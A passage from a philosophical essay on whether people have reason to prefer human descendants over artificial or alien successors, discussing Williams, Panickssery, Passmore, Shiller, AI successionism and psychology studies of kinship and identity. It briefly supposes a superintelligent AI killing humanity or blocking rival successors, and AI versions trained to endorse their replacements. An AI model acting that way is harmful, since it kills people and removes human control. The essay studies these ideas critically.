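Williams then imagines aliens who are cleverer and better than people and who conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices, or without us. He doubts that his critics could refuse to cooperate with them. Someone who resists out of loyalty to humanity is using an existing ethical idea, similar to the loyalty of a cultural group that refuses assimilation. For Williams, the remaining question is "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*,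 2011). He also warned that the hope of improving ourselves can come dangerously close to self-hatred, a concern relevant to anyone who wants to redesign humanity to remove all its faults.

The third step is the most doubtful. Julian Savulescu replies that one can think suffering is bad without believing in any cosmic order, and most people would say that pain is bad for whoever feels it, whether or not humans care. He also argues that a racist could copy Williams's defence by giving up false claims about intelligence and just saying "he's one of us". Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work. Racists have tended to offer bad justifications, whereas people who favour humans mostly treat "it's a human being" as reason enough. Williams accepted that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

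We can better separate acceptable loyalties from the ones we condemn by looking at how they affect outsiders. A Welsh speaker who spends her evenings keeping Welsh alive wrongs nobody, but a doctor who treats only Welsh speakers wrongs the patients she turns away. If Ada's attachment to humanity only adds to what she owes everyone, it can give her reason to put more effort into A's future than B's, but it doesn't excuse mistreating B if its members can suffer. Even this limited defence assumes that species membership is the right kind of tie, and on Kolodny's account it involves no more history of encounters than race does. Deneen (2002), in *Finding humanity in movie aliens*, grants that the human prejudice has done some good by promoting human rights, but worries that it may be inseparable from other prejudices, such as the belief that the universe is a resource for our benefit.

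Loyalty might also have to be mutual. A post for the Canadian Philosophical Association describes imaginary future humans who torture children as an art form and consider us too primitive to count as part of their "us". The post concludes that we should not count them as part of ours either, and that we should help a rival species, unrelated to humans, if it supports what we care most about. This makes attachment depend on shared values again. Ada's love for her grandson does not depend on them, though she would presumably refuse to help him torture anyone.

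### The family analogy

In 2025 the AI researcher Nina Panickssery used family attachment to argue against replacing humanity with better beings. She concedes that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She thinks biology gave her this preference for her family, and she does not expect a stranger to prefer her family to his own, but she expects most people to share her preference for humanity. If extinction were nearly certain, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy AI successor, but she rejects the idea of choosing extinction so that a superior successor could replace humanity.

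One could reply that a preference needs more than a biological origin to deserve respect, because biology also inclines people to hurt those who oppose them, an inclination they are right to resist. Panickssery's preference is still easier to defend than aggression, because in her example someone proposes to harm her relatives and she only wants to stop it. The analogy is weaker for people who don't exist yet. If Ada's daughter freely decides to have no children, nobody has killed or sterilised anyone, and Ada's disappointment gives her no right to prevent it.

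Panickssery accepts radical change in humanity if it comes through extremely gradual improvement, each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, and nobody is "replaced" at any particular moment. She compares this with the evolution of humans from chimpanzees (strictly, from an ancestor we share with them). She contrasts it with a planet where chimpanzees raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. B is closer to the llamas, because people built it to be useful and it did not come from them by reproduction.

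She tests her view on two further cases. In one, a computer simulates her and her family, and their descendants evolve inside it very quickly before coming out to repopulate the world. She thinks this might be acceptable if the simulation had no errors and the simulated people lived lives as real as ours. It would also have to simulate every intermediate person in full, because she values her children for themselves and not for their ability to produce grandchildren. So neither how fast her successors change nor what they are made of is decisive for her. In the other case, she edits herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant. She is uncertain about this, but thinks she might agree if she could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it. In practice, she thinks the risk of mistakes is too high, because biology and evolution already provide a reliable process of improvement and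 reflection.

### Can every step be right and the end wrong?

Her condition about endorsement allows a lineage to get worse by everyone's standards. Suppose people care about community and freedom, and each generation reacts against its parents. Ada's generation counts a unit of community twice as heavily as a unit of freedom, the next generation does the opposite, and so on. Ada's generation gives up 3 units of freedom to gain 2 of community. Its children then give up 3 units of community to gain 2 of freedom, which leaves them with one unit less of each than Ada's generation started with.

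| | Community | Freedom | Score by Ada's generation | Score by its children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| After Ada's generation acts | 12 | 7 | 31 | 26 |
| After its children act | 9 | 9 | 27 | 27 |

Each generation raises its own score, yet both would prefer the starting situation. If this continues for sixteen generations, community and freedom both fall from 10 to 2, even though no one ever makes a change they think is for the worse.

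Even without such a cycle, the first generation may reject the final result of a series of changes, even if someone endorsed each step. One of Panickssery's readers described this happening in his own life. In 2010, he was horrified by the changes that turned him into the person he was in 2025, and he fought them for months. He now endorses them fully and expects more changes of the same kind. Reflection altered which changes he would approve of, so asking him at each step gives a different answer from asking him once at the beginning.

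Ada could require every generation to satisfy all the earlier ones, but this would let the dead veto change and might have kept slavery going. She could instead approve a method of change in advance, whatever it leads to, but this brings back the problem that reasonable people can reach different conclusions. In B, the company could also manufacture endorsement by training each version to approve of the next. And in Panickssery's example of acceptable change, no ape endorsed becoming human. That example is attractive because parents kept having and raising children they cared for, which is a different condition from approving of how things turn out.

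### Passmore's chain of love

In *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974), the Australian philosopher John Passmore based concern for posterity on love. He thought that people cannot love their grandchildren's grandchildren, because nobody can love what they do not know. But people who love their grandchildren hope that those grandchildren will have grandchildren to love too. Each generation looks after the next, and this forms a chain of love that extends much further than any one person's affection. Passmore also included love of places, institutions and forms of activity in this chain.

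Ada's love for her granddaughter gives her some reason to care about people who will live after everyone who knew her has died, because her granddaughter's life will go better if the people her granddaughter loves can also love someone in safety. This indirect reason presumably weakens with each link in the chain of attachments, but it requires no genetic relation.

B could belong to the chain only if each earlier member cared about the next. If Ada's granddaughter helped to build the first version and came to love it, Ada would have some reason to hope it fared well. But if the first version did not care about the second, the chain would end with the first. A hundred versions that each approved of the next but felt nothing for it would satisfy a rule of step-by-step endorsement without continuing the chain.

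The chain of love is a poor guide to dangers that skip generations. If a store of poison will begin to leak in three hundred years, each of the first eleven generations can care devotedly for its children and still pass the store on without making it safe. Passmore's account explains why Ada wants a decent world for her grandchildren, but it connects her to a threat to the twelfth generation only indirectly, through the hopes of the generations in between.

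### People now alive and the human species

Loyalty to the people now alive does not automatically extend to everyone who will descend from them. Someone might reason that "humanity" can mean either the eight billion people who exist or the species with all its possible descendants, and that she is loyal only to the first. Her loyalty might give her a reason to support faster AI progress if it would bring cures in time to save old people, even if machines later outnumbered humans. If she also included beings who do not exist yet, she could include the AIs that will live among people now alive as readily as remote biological descendants whom none of those people will meet. The AIs would also probably be more powerful allies.

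The appeal to powerful allies is about self-interest and would apply equally to well-armed aliens. The rest of the argument is stronger. It is an objection to anyone who moves from affection for actual people to a preference for human DNA without explaining how one leads to the other. One explanation is that most people now alive want human descendants, so loyalty to them means giving weight to that wish. But then the preference for A lasts only as long as people have the wish. If the next generation grew up with machines and thought of them as family, the same loyalty would favour B.

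AIs that do not yet exist have no wishes to frustrate, so nobody wrongs them by never building them. A defender of the species might make this point, but it applies equally to great-grandchildren who have not been conceived.

### Caring less about the far future than about strangers

All these views try to extend attachment into the future. In the top-up model, a remote descendant never counts for less than a stranger alive today. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, argues that attachment should not extend to the very distant future, and that we have reason to care less about people tens of thousands of years from now than about living strangers to whom we have no special tie. He assumes that a good life consists at least partly of things like friendship, achievement and virtue, not just pleasure or satisfied desires, and that in the far future such goods will take forms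 we cannot imagine or do much to influence.

Riedener's argument from authenticity starts with Leah, who teaches Zen in Melbourne but finds meditation tedious and doesn't really understand the philosophy. She organises her life around something whose value she does not appreciate. Riedener suggests that far-future people might enjoy "schmusic", in which performers move magnets around listeners who can sense magnetic fields. It would bewilder us. We don't even know that schmusic will exist, so anyone who works for the good of such people can only aim for them to live well, whatever that involves. He compares this to praising something without knowing whether it is a book or an orphanage. Someone who gives to a charity for the living doesn't know exactly whom she will help either, but she knows what sort of thing makes their lives good.

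The argument from meaning uses the example of Egan, a sperm donor, and Djamila, who raises the resulting child, Imani, alone. Imani has a good life, and at fifty she finds Egan, who is delighted and says her happiness gives as much meaning to his life as to Djamila's. He seems to be wrong, and would still be wrong if he had once hailed a taxi that would otherwise have run Imani over. On Riedener's account, a good result adds meaning to someone's life to the extent that it expresses her values, talents or character. Imani's virtues and friendships express Djamila's years of care, while Egan's help was mostly accidental. Our relation to people living a million years from now is more like Egan's relation to Imani than Djamila's.

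Riedener thinks we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now. But he also thinks that someone who decided everything by its effects in a million years would be alienated from her own life, and that she would have no obligation to live like that, however many future people there might be. His argument would be much weaker if pleasure were the only good, since we already understand pleasure.

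It also treats biological and artificial successors alike, because what matters is how strange their lives are and how little we shaped them. A fast series of redesigns could make B as strange within decades as A might become in a hundred thousand years. The engineers who shaped the first version would be in roughly Djamila's position, but only for the first few versions.

Attachment may offer a reply to the argument from authenticity. Suppose Ada pays for her daughter's drum lessons although she can't stand drumming and sees no value in it. Unlike Leah's teaching, her support comes from love for her daughter, who does see value in it. Ada will never know anyone in the far future as she knows her daughter, but she does know her family and humanity, and Riedener himself allows that people may genuinely appreciate the long-term flourishing of the species. She could want either her family or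 humanity to go on finding things worth loving, including magnets.

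## Whether humanity survives if its successors replace it

If Ada wants humanity to go on finding things worth loving, it matters what counts as humanity going on. People who write about human extinction have to decide which successors count as humanity's, much as Ada has to decide which count as her own. If the last human being had died but the machines in B were thriving, some writers would say that humanity had died out, and others that it had only changed its form.

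### Where writers on extinction draw the line

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) starts from a minimal definition, on which human extinction has occurred if there were instances of humanity at one time and none at some later time. This leaves open what counts as an instance of humanity. On a narrow definition, only members of Homo sapiens count, so humanity dies out with the species even if the species leaves successors. On a broad definition, humanity dies out only if the species leaves no suitable successors.

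Writers who prefer a broad definition disagree about which successors count. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosopher Toby Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. The table shows, for each definition, whether humanity would still exist if only one of Ada's four candidates were left.

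| Sole survivors | Homo sapiens only | Bostrom | Ord | Greaves and MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: her great-grandchildren | Yes, until they become another species | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: the machine lineage | No | Yes, if intelligent | Yes, if they are moral agents | Yes, if they have comparable moral status and count as descendants |
| C: the merged lineage | No | As for B, if the rival also began on Earth | As for B | As for B |
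| D: the like-minded civilisation | No | No | No | No |

D meets none of the definitions, so sharing our values is not enough under any of them. Bostrom's definition does not require descent from humans either. If octopuses evolved the intelligence to do engineering ten million years after the last human died, they would count as Earth-originating intelligent life, although we would have done nothing to produce them. Ord's definition would exclude them.

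Bostrom counts something as an existential risk if it threatens either to end intelligent life that originated on Earth or to destroy, permanently and drastically, its potential for desirable development. A superintelligent AI that killed everyone and then only made paperclips would bring about the second outcome but not the first, because the AI would itself be intelligent and come from Earth. For Bostrom, then, whether a replacement is a catastrophe depends mostly on how good the successor's future is.

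Ord's definition and Greaves and MacAskill's can also give different answers about B. A moral agent must be able to act on moral reasons, so a newborn baby has moral status but is not yet a moral agent. A machine that reasoned well about ethics but felt nothing might be a moral agent without moral status. If the successors in B were like this, humanity would survive by Ord's definition but perhaps not by Greaves and MacAskill's.

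None of these definitions settles how bad a replacement would be. Torres remarks that if an AI that qualified as "humanity" killed all eight billion of us, this would be more like genocide than omnicide (the murder of everyone), but we would all still be dead. Torres therefore distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process, so nothing bad would happen if everybody freely chose to have no children, with or without successors. Torres holds this view with some qualifications.

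Others think that being extinct involves a further loss. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if our species lasted another ten million years, with a constant population and hundred-year lives, there could be 500 trillion more people. Whether B could make up for losing them depends on why their absence matters. If what matters is the number of happy lives, or completing a scientific theory of the universe, B might do as well or better. If the loss is that the human family has ended, B could make up for it only by being part of that family.

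### What "we" are

We could decide whether B belongs with us by asking what kind of thing each of us is. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli argues that people care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is *our* survival, so a theory of what we are affects what counts as our extinction. He compares animalist theories with psychological ones. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism, while supporters of the psychological approach hold that each of us is a mind or self, which lasts as long as enough memories, intentions and other mental states continue in the right way.

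Neither theory fits easily with the broad definitions. Strict animalists must say that we would die out if our descendants evolved into a new species, even if they still spoke our languages and enjoyed our books. Sauchelli describes a property, H, that belongs to members of Homo sapiens and to any other biological organisms properly related to them, for instance by ancestry and culture. An animalist could say that having H makes someone one of us. But suppose a damaged environment forces people to replace their bodies with artificial parts, keeping only the upper parts of their brains. The original organisms would no longer exist, so this kind of animalist would have to say the operation made us extinct, even if everyone woke up remembering their lives and later grew new biological bodies. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree, which gives them a reason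 to prefer the psychological approach.

On that approach, machines can count as some of us only if they can have the right mental states. Some philosophers think these states require living tissue. Functionalists think that anything organised in the right way can have them, whatever it is made of. The table applies each view to Sauchelli's cases and to the civilisation in D, which he does not discuss.

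| What we are | Descendants of a new species | People with only the upper brain left | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Homo sapiens | No | No | No | No |
| Organisms with H | Yes | No | No | No |
| Minds that need living tissue | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if biological and enough like us |
| Minds of any material | Yes | Yes | Yes, if enough like us | Yes, if enough like us |

The last column shows what is missing from the psychological approach. If having the right kind of mind were enough to make a being one of us, an alien that had never heard of Earth could be one of us. We could exclude it by requiring that the mind also come from ours in some way, but we can't work out which way from a theory of what kind of thing we are.

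On this approach, if our survival requires continuous memories, an event that wiped everyone's memory could end our existence while leaving eight billion healthy bodies. Some animalists, however, hold that a corpse is still a human organism. On their view, we would not be extinct under the minimal definition until the last body had decayed.

In *'Humanity'*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns suggests that most people think of humanity as something like a corporate body, independent of its members, rather than as all the humans who are alive. This fits ordinary speech better than a theory about individuals does, because humanity has already outlived almost everyone who ever belonged to it. She would include human bodies in the definition, together with reason, culture and flourishing, because it may matter to us that the beings who go on achieving things have human bodies. Sauchelli objects that we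 need a strong enough reason why this kinship should matter. But someone who loves humanity may need no further reason, just as a person needs none for preferring her family's rug to her neighbour's.

Sauchelli doubts that any present AI system could be one of us, because he is not convinced that digital systems can have consciousness of our kind. He adds that a machine might deserve as much moral recognition as we do without being one of us.

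### Shiller's case for replacing ourselves

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), Derek Shiller argues that we should bring about our own extinction if we can create artificial beings who would live much better lives.

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our worst traits, such as cruelty, desires that nobody could satisfy and bodies that decay with age.
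3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we ought to make it, even when this alters who will be born.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial beings could use them to live better lives than humans can.
5. We could hand over these resources at a low cost to ourselves, by having fewer children or none.
6. So once we can create such beings, we should let humanity die out and devote its resources to them.

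Shiller rules out force and suicide, and accepts that a right to reproductive freedom might permit anyone to have human children. He concludes only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing to do. He thinks the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company, so they need not be lonely.

Shiller defends the third premise by starting from a principle many people already accept, that it would be wrong to keep warming the planet for a small economic gain, even though the people who suffered would owe their existence to that choice. The choice wouldn't make those people worse off, because if we had chosen differently, others would have lived instead. The wrong must therefore lie in choosing a worse future over a better one. Shiller argues that if we have a reason not to choose a worse future, we have a matching reason to choose a better one. He adds that most large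 policies have both good and bad effects on the far future, so if only the bad effects counted, we could hardly do anything.

He also answers three objections. The first is that struggle and failure make life meaningful. He replies that we could give artificial beings whatever amount of both is best for them, even gambling problems if those would help. The second is that medicine could perfect human beings instead. He replies that perfected humans would still need space and large areas of farmland to feed them. The third is that humans add to the diversity of the world. He replies that machines could be far more varied than we are, or that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

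The last suggestion weakens the case for complete extinction. Suppose a plot of land can support either one person with a well-being of 50 or three artificial beings with a well-being of 80 each. A hundred plots of artificial beings then have a total well-being of 24,000. If humans keep one of the plots, the total is 23,810, less than 1 per cent lower. An argument from well-being therefore supports a small human population almost as well as none. That would not satisfy Panickssery, who would rather our actual descendants spread over the planets, even if more slowly and with less total well-being.

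The fifth premise is harder to defend than Shiller suggests, because people can lose something that matters to them without feeling any discomfort. If a council demolished Ada's family home while she was on a pleasant holiday, she would still have lost her home. Shiller grants that we are attached to our species but compares the attachment to biases in favour of one's own race or sex. That comparison is a good objection to someone who thinks human happiness is worth more than equal happiness in a machine, but Ada can accept that the two are worth the same and still count the end of humanity as a loss to her. A large enough gain for the machines might outweigh her loss, but the loss should still be weighed against it.

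Shiller's premises also have nothing to do with descent. He calls the artificial beings our progeny, but the argument would be the same if someone else had made them. If the people in D could live better on Earth than we do, with fewer resources, and were willing to move here, we would have the same reason to leave the planet to them. So if the argument succeeds, it shows that certain successors would be good, but not that they would be ours.

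### Valuing humanity as an end

Someone can reject replacement without appealing to her own ties to humanity. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other, which he calls the final value of humanity, is that humanity is valuable as an end and the right response to this value is to try to sustain it.

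The difference resembles the one Cohen drew between valuing a statue and valuing only the beauty it contains. A person who values humanity for its own sake can regret its end even if B contains more happiness. B might also be valuable for its own sake, but it would be a separate valuable thing and would not preserve humanity.

Frick's approach also suits people who doubt that there is any reason to create happy lives as such. Many philosophers find it intuitive that adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. John Broome objected that this neutrality is "greedy", because it can offset real harms. For example, a replacement might make the last humans slightly worse off but add a trillion happy machines. If the addition is neutral in a way that makes the two outcomes hard to rank, the replacement may be no worse overall, even though its only effect on people who would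 have existed anyway is to harm them. If humanity has final value, there can be a strong reason to sustain it regardless of how many people are added.

But Frick's view needs an account of what it takes for humanity to survive, and according to Finneron-Burns, Frick raises this question at the end of his article without giving a positive answer. B might continue the valuable thing if it is a tradition of reasoning and art, but cannot if it is a particular species with a particular history. The reason Frick describes is also impartial, like Cohen's reason to keep a valuable thing as the particular thing it is, so it does not explain what makes humanity ours.

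The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial ones that will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending it eventually. Our descendants may then face a conflict, possibly a tragic one, between duties to what is theirs and a duty to let humanity end. Ada could recognise this conflict without concluding that one side was mistaken.

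### Successors as insurance

Shiller would replace humanity to improve the world, but Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose artificial successors only as a precaution, in case the climate or an incurable virus slowly makes human life impossible. They argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and borrow the philosopher Guy Kahane's idea that a thing's importance depends on its share of all the value there is. If nothing beyond Earth has any value, the end of life here might be the end of value in the universe. They conclude that before we die out, we should pass on as much of our value as we can to "heirs" who are at least conscious or rational.

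These heirs would be humanoid robots. Lavazza and Vilaça would train an AI system to have typically human dispositions and as much knowledge as possible, rather than copy anybody's mind into the robots. Because people would disagree about which human characteristics to pass on, and might have little time for democratic debate, Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting an algorithm help to choose. The makers would then have rather indirect control over their heirs. An algorithm trained on human preferences might also select the traits people like in one another, which may not be the ones a civilisation needs to survive.

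Alexandre Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that the proposal accepts extinction too readily when people should concentrate on preventing it. He also asks how valuable the successors' future would be if they were not conscious. Both concerns affect whether the insurance is worth its price. Suppose that a sum of money could either reduce the chance of extinction from 10 to 9 per cent, or pay for successors who would preserve a fraction *f* of the value of a human future, *V*, if extinction happened. Prevention then adds 0.01*V* in expectation, and the successors add

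0.10 × *f* × *V*.

The successors are the better investment only if *f* is more than a tenth. If they feel nothing, *f* may be close to zero. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that even unconscious successors could preserve our knowledge and skills as a gift to any aliens who came to Earth. That would be worth something only if aliens who could value the gift arrived, and if such aliens exist, the end of life on Earth would not end all value.

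In reply to Erler, Lavazza and Vilaça argue that the successors would still be worth creating, but that we should not create them to hasten our extinction. The proposal is easiest to defend if it does not reduce efforts to prevent extinction, just as writing a will does not make people less careful about their safety.

They also consider a threat from a superintelligent AI, which they suggest might be a "super-successor" because humans created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother Abel but whose offspring included both good and bad people. Erler notes that such an AI would probably want the computing resources that the planned successors needed, and so might prevent us from creating them. Even if the AI counts as a descendant, it is odd to call it an heir if it takes humanity's place by killing us. Cain was still his parents' child after the murder, but they had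 no reason to be glad that he, and not Abel, would carry on the line.

### The dispute over AI successionism

In the past few years, some technologists have argued for replacing humanity even without a catastrophe. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes a symposium in New York in September 2025 about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness and the capacity for moral value to a flame, and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? On this view, a worthy successor must have conscious experience and moral value of its own, and be able to spread and enlarge these far beyond anything humans could achieve.

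Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* sets conditions that are closer to ordinary human life. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, were clearly distinct individuals, and had art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He notes that AIs with almost any goal could develop some of these, since even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics to make better ones, but art and music might not develop this way.

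Neither set of conditions requires descent, so the civilisation in D could satisfy both. A researcher from a large AI company gave Samuel a different kind of reason over drinks after the symposium. He didn't mind if humans failed to survive, because developers had trained AI on human text and so the human spirit would live on in it. He was claiming that the machines would be ours. But the first version of B also learned from human text, and a hundred redesigns could remove nearly everything it learned. His reason would then no longer apply, while Faggella's could still hold if the machines were conscious and flourishing.

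Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to us. This argument resembles Bernard Williams's defence of the human prejudice and shares its weakness, which is that a machine's pain would presumably matter to the machine.

Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, tries to explain why such views spread. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous but want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete or afraid of being on the losing side of history. Kulveit expects ideas to spread if they relieve these tensions by making AI developers heroes, placing them on the right side of history and promising a good future. Successionism does all three, and it can draw on familiar ideas, such as Moravec's idea that machines are our "mind children". The computer scientist Richard Sutton says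 AI will be like our children, whom we guide and teach but let grow into their own beings.

One reader objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a similar essay about people who fear AI. The objection seems right, because a belief that comforts people may still be true, and Kulveit says he is not asking whether successionism is true. But his account still gives developers a good reason to check their reasoning with someone who has nothing to gain from the conclusion.

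In an appendix, Kulveit gives arguments against succession. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would probably require force or trickery. Defenders of succession sometimes argue that some form of it might be desirable one day, then treat this as support for the forms that are likely to happen soon. And since we don't fully understand consciousness or value, we might destroy something whose importance we had not recognised. These are good arguments against hurrying, but, as Kulveit accepts, they don't settle what a wiser humanity might freely choose after long reflection. He also thinks that extinction would betray earlier generations who struggled and sacrificed so that we could live. But some of them might have been proud to have machines as successors, and others would already be horrified by us.

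### Transformed humans and separate machines

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the debate has overlooked a division among people who want something "posthuman" to take over. Some want successors who are transformed humans, such as people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Others, the AI successionists, want us to build separate beings that will displace us. Torres cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as someone who does not appear to be a successionist but thinks we will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines.

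Torres also distinguishes wanting posthumans to live alongside Homo sapiens from wanting them to replace it, but thinks coexistence would lead to replacement, because posthumans would find us useless and want our resources. This is a prediction about what posthumans would value. In the illustration with a hundred plots, they would give up less than 1 per cent of the total by leaving us one. Posthumans who cared at all about where they came from might accept that loss, but those who cared only about efficiency would not. Our safety would therefore depend on the reverse of Ada's question, namely whether successors have reason to care about their ancestors.

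Torres describes the difference between the two kinds of successor as one of evolutionary lineage. But an uploaded mind has no DNA, so genetic relation does not distinguish it from B. They differ because the uploaded mind, if uploading works, continues a particular person's memories and character, while the first version of B continues nobody's. The difference is clearest at the start. Suppose an uploaded person begins with all of her human values and habits of thought, the first version of B has 40 per cent of them, and each redesign preserves 95 per cent of what is left.

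| Redesigns | Uploaded person's lineage | B | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 60 |
| 10 | 60% | 24% | 36 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 3.1% | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.4 |

After about eighteen redesigns, the uploaded person's successors are no more like her than the first version of B was. How carefully people redesign a lineage can matter more than how it began. If each redesign of B preserved 99.5 per cent instead, B would still have about 24 per cent of the original human features after a hundred redesigns, forty times as much as the uploaded person's lineage.

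One could reply that even the hundredth version of the uploaded person is still connected to an original human mind by overlapping chains of memory and intention, while B never was. But there are many cases in between. A scan might capture only part of someone's brain, and engineers might fill the gaps with a model trained on other people's writing. As the captured share falls, the result changes from a transformed human to something much more like B, with no more of a natural boundary than in Parfit's Combined Spectrum. And if an uploaded person merges with an AI, as some of the people Torres describes hope to do, the result has both kinds of history.

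The distinction matters most to the people alive when the change happens. If uploading preserves what they care about in survival, they have a strong reason to prefer it to a future in which separate machines outlive them. Ada will have died long before, so she has no such reason. A distant successor that began as a stranger's uploaded mind might retain less of her culture than B does.

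## Experiments and surveys on what people treat as their own

Several arguments about successors rely on claims about what most people feel. Panickssery expects most people to share her preference for humanity over better replacements. One of Hanson's readers doubted that people care about descendants just because they are descendants. Psychologists have tested related claims by measuring what people will do for their relatives and by asking people when a changed person or object is still the same one.

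### Pain for relatives

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping relatives at a cost to oneself. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for such help can spread if

*rB* > *C*,

where *B* is the benefit to the recipient and *C* the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring, and *r* is the probability that the two share a given gene by descent. For a brother or sister, *r* is 1/2, and for a first cousin it is 1/8. Selection would therefore favour giving up one child of one's own if a cousin gained more than eight as a result.

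Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007), in *Kinship and altruism*, tested whether people follow this pattern when helping is painful. Participants sat against a wall as if on a chair, a ski-training exercise that becomes much more painful after about 100 seconds. The longer they held the position, the more money they or someone else received. In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students earned 40p for every 20 seconds. On successive days they did the exercise for themselves, for a parent or sibling, for a more distant relative such as an aunt or nephew, and for a cousin. The experimenters posted a cheque to the relative and did not explain the study's purpose until the end.

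The students held the position longest for themselves. They held it longer for parents and siblings than for aunts and nephews, but there was no difference between aunts and nephews (*r* = 1/4) and cousins (*r* = 1/8). Even the evidence that they held it longer for parents and siblings is not very secure, because Madsen and colleagues tested only for a difference in the direction they had predicted. A test for a difference in either direction would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* ≈ 0.07). Two further experiments brought the total to about 150 people, including Zulus in rural South Africa. According to BBC News' *Pain all relative, scientists say* (2007), people in every group endured more pain for closer relatives.

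This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because the pain and the money were real. But people usually know a sister better than a cousin and love her more, so the students' behaviour may reflect attachment rather than genes. Madsen and colleagues tried to rule out the hope of being repaid, partly by including a best friend, who could return the favour, and a children's charity, which could not. They also made sure that all the relatives were biological, which excluded adopted siblings, who could best have shown whether genes or attachment mattered. The first experiment included none of the students' children or grandchildren, so it is only indirect evidence about concern for descendants. If the exercise can't detect a difference between 1/4 and 1/8, it can hardly show whether people care about a descendant ten generations on, for whom *r* is 1/1,024.

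### Care for adopted children

Adoption separates genes from upbringing. Gibson (2009) reports a 2007 finding by the sociologists Hamilton, Cheng and Powell that children in adoptive households received more parental investment than children living with two genetic parents. Gibson explains that a strict reading of kin selection theory predicts instead that parents will abuse and neglect adopted children even more often than stepchildren, because an adopted child shares no genes with anyone in the household.

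This does not mean that parents care more for children who lack their genes, because adoptive parents have usually wanted a child for years and had to satisfy an agency that they could look after one, whereas some genetic parents never planned to have children. It is fairer to compare adopted and genetic children of the same parents. When researchers did this in 2015, the adopted children were rated higher than their siblings on unfavourable traits but no differently on favourable ones. The genetic children also had higher IQ scores, so the ratings may reflect real differences as well as any favouritism.

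Still, the results from adoptive households are strong evidence against the claim that people need a genetic tie to treat a child as their own. They are much less informative about B, which most people will have no part in raising.

### Which changes seem to matter most

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, studied which changes to a person others regard as the most serious. In their first experiment, 148 Americans read about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after an accident. Depending on the version of the story, he recovers completely or loses his ability to recognise objects, the memories of his own life, his desires, or his moral conscience. Participants then rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

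In a second experiment, 209 Americans imagined pills that each removed one trait and left everything else alone. They rated the resulting change from 0 per cent ("They're the same person as before") to 100 per cent ("They're completely different now").

| What the person loses | Jim's story (1 to 7) | Pills (average change) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | – |
| Perception (in Jim's story, recognising objects) | 2.7 | 38% |
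| Memories | 3.7 | 39% |
| Desires and preferences | 3.7 | 40% |
| Personality traits such as shyness | – | 52% |
| Moral traits | 4.8 | 61% |

Only the loss of moral conscience moved the average answer past the neutral point of 4, towards the view that the patient was no longer Jim. Moral traits also ranked first in experiments about souls moving to new bodies, reincarnation, and meeting a friend again after forty years. In the reincarnation experiment, 118 people chose one trait from each pair. They expected honesty to survive in 89 per cent of the trials where it appeared, but intelligence in only 38 per cent.

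Some memories also mattered a good deal. People thought that losing cherished memories of time with one's parents would change a person by 53 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for losing memories of commuting. They put the change at 69 per cent for being unable to recognise loved ones and 19 per cent for being unable to recognise celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that memories matter mainly because they connect us to other people.

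Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that changes in widely shared moral beliefs seemed to affect identity more than changes in controversial ones, and that the expected effect on relationships helped to explain the difference. If people think about lineages in the same way, a redesign of B that removed its kindness would disturb them more than one that removed its knowledge of history or its taste in music. They might also care less than Ada would about the loss of her more controversial causes.

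The traits that seem most essential to a person are often not distinctive. Empathy seems more essential than most memories, even though nearly everyone has some empathy and few people have exactly Ada's memories. Similarly, the civilisation in D could be honest and kind without having learned to be so from anyone on Earth. Moral character may therefore show whether a lineage has stayed the same, but not whose lineage it is.

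### Improvement and decline

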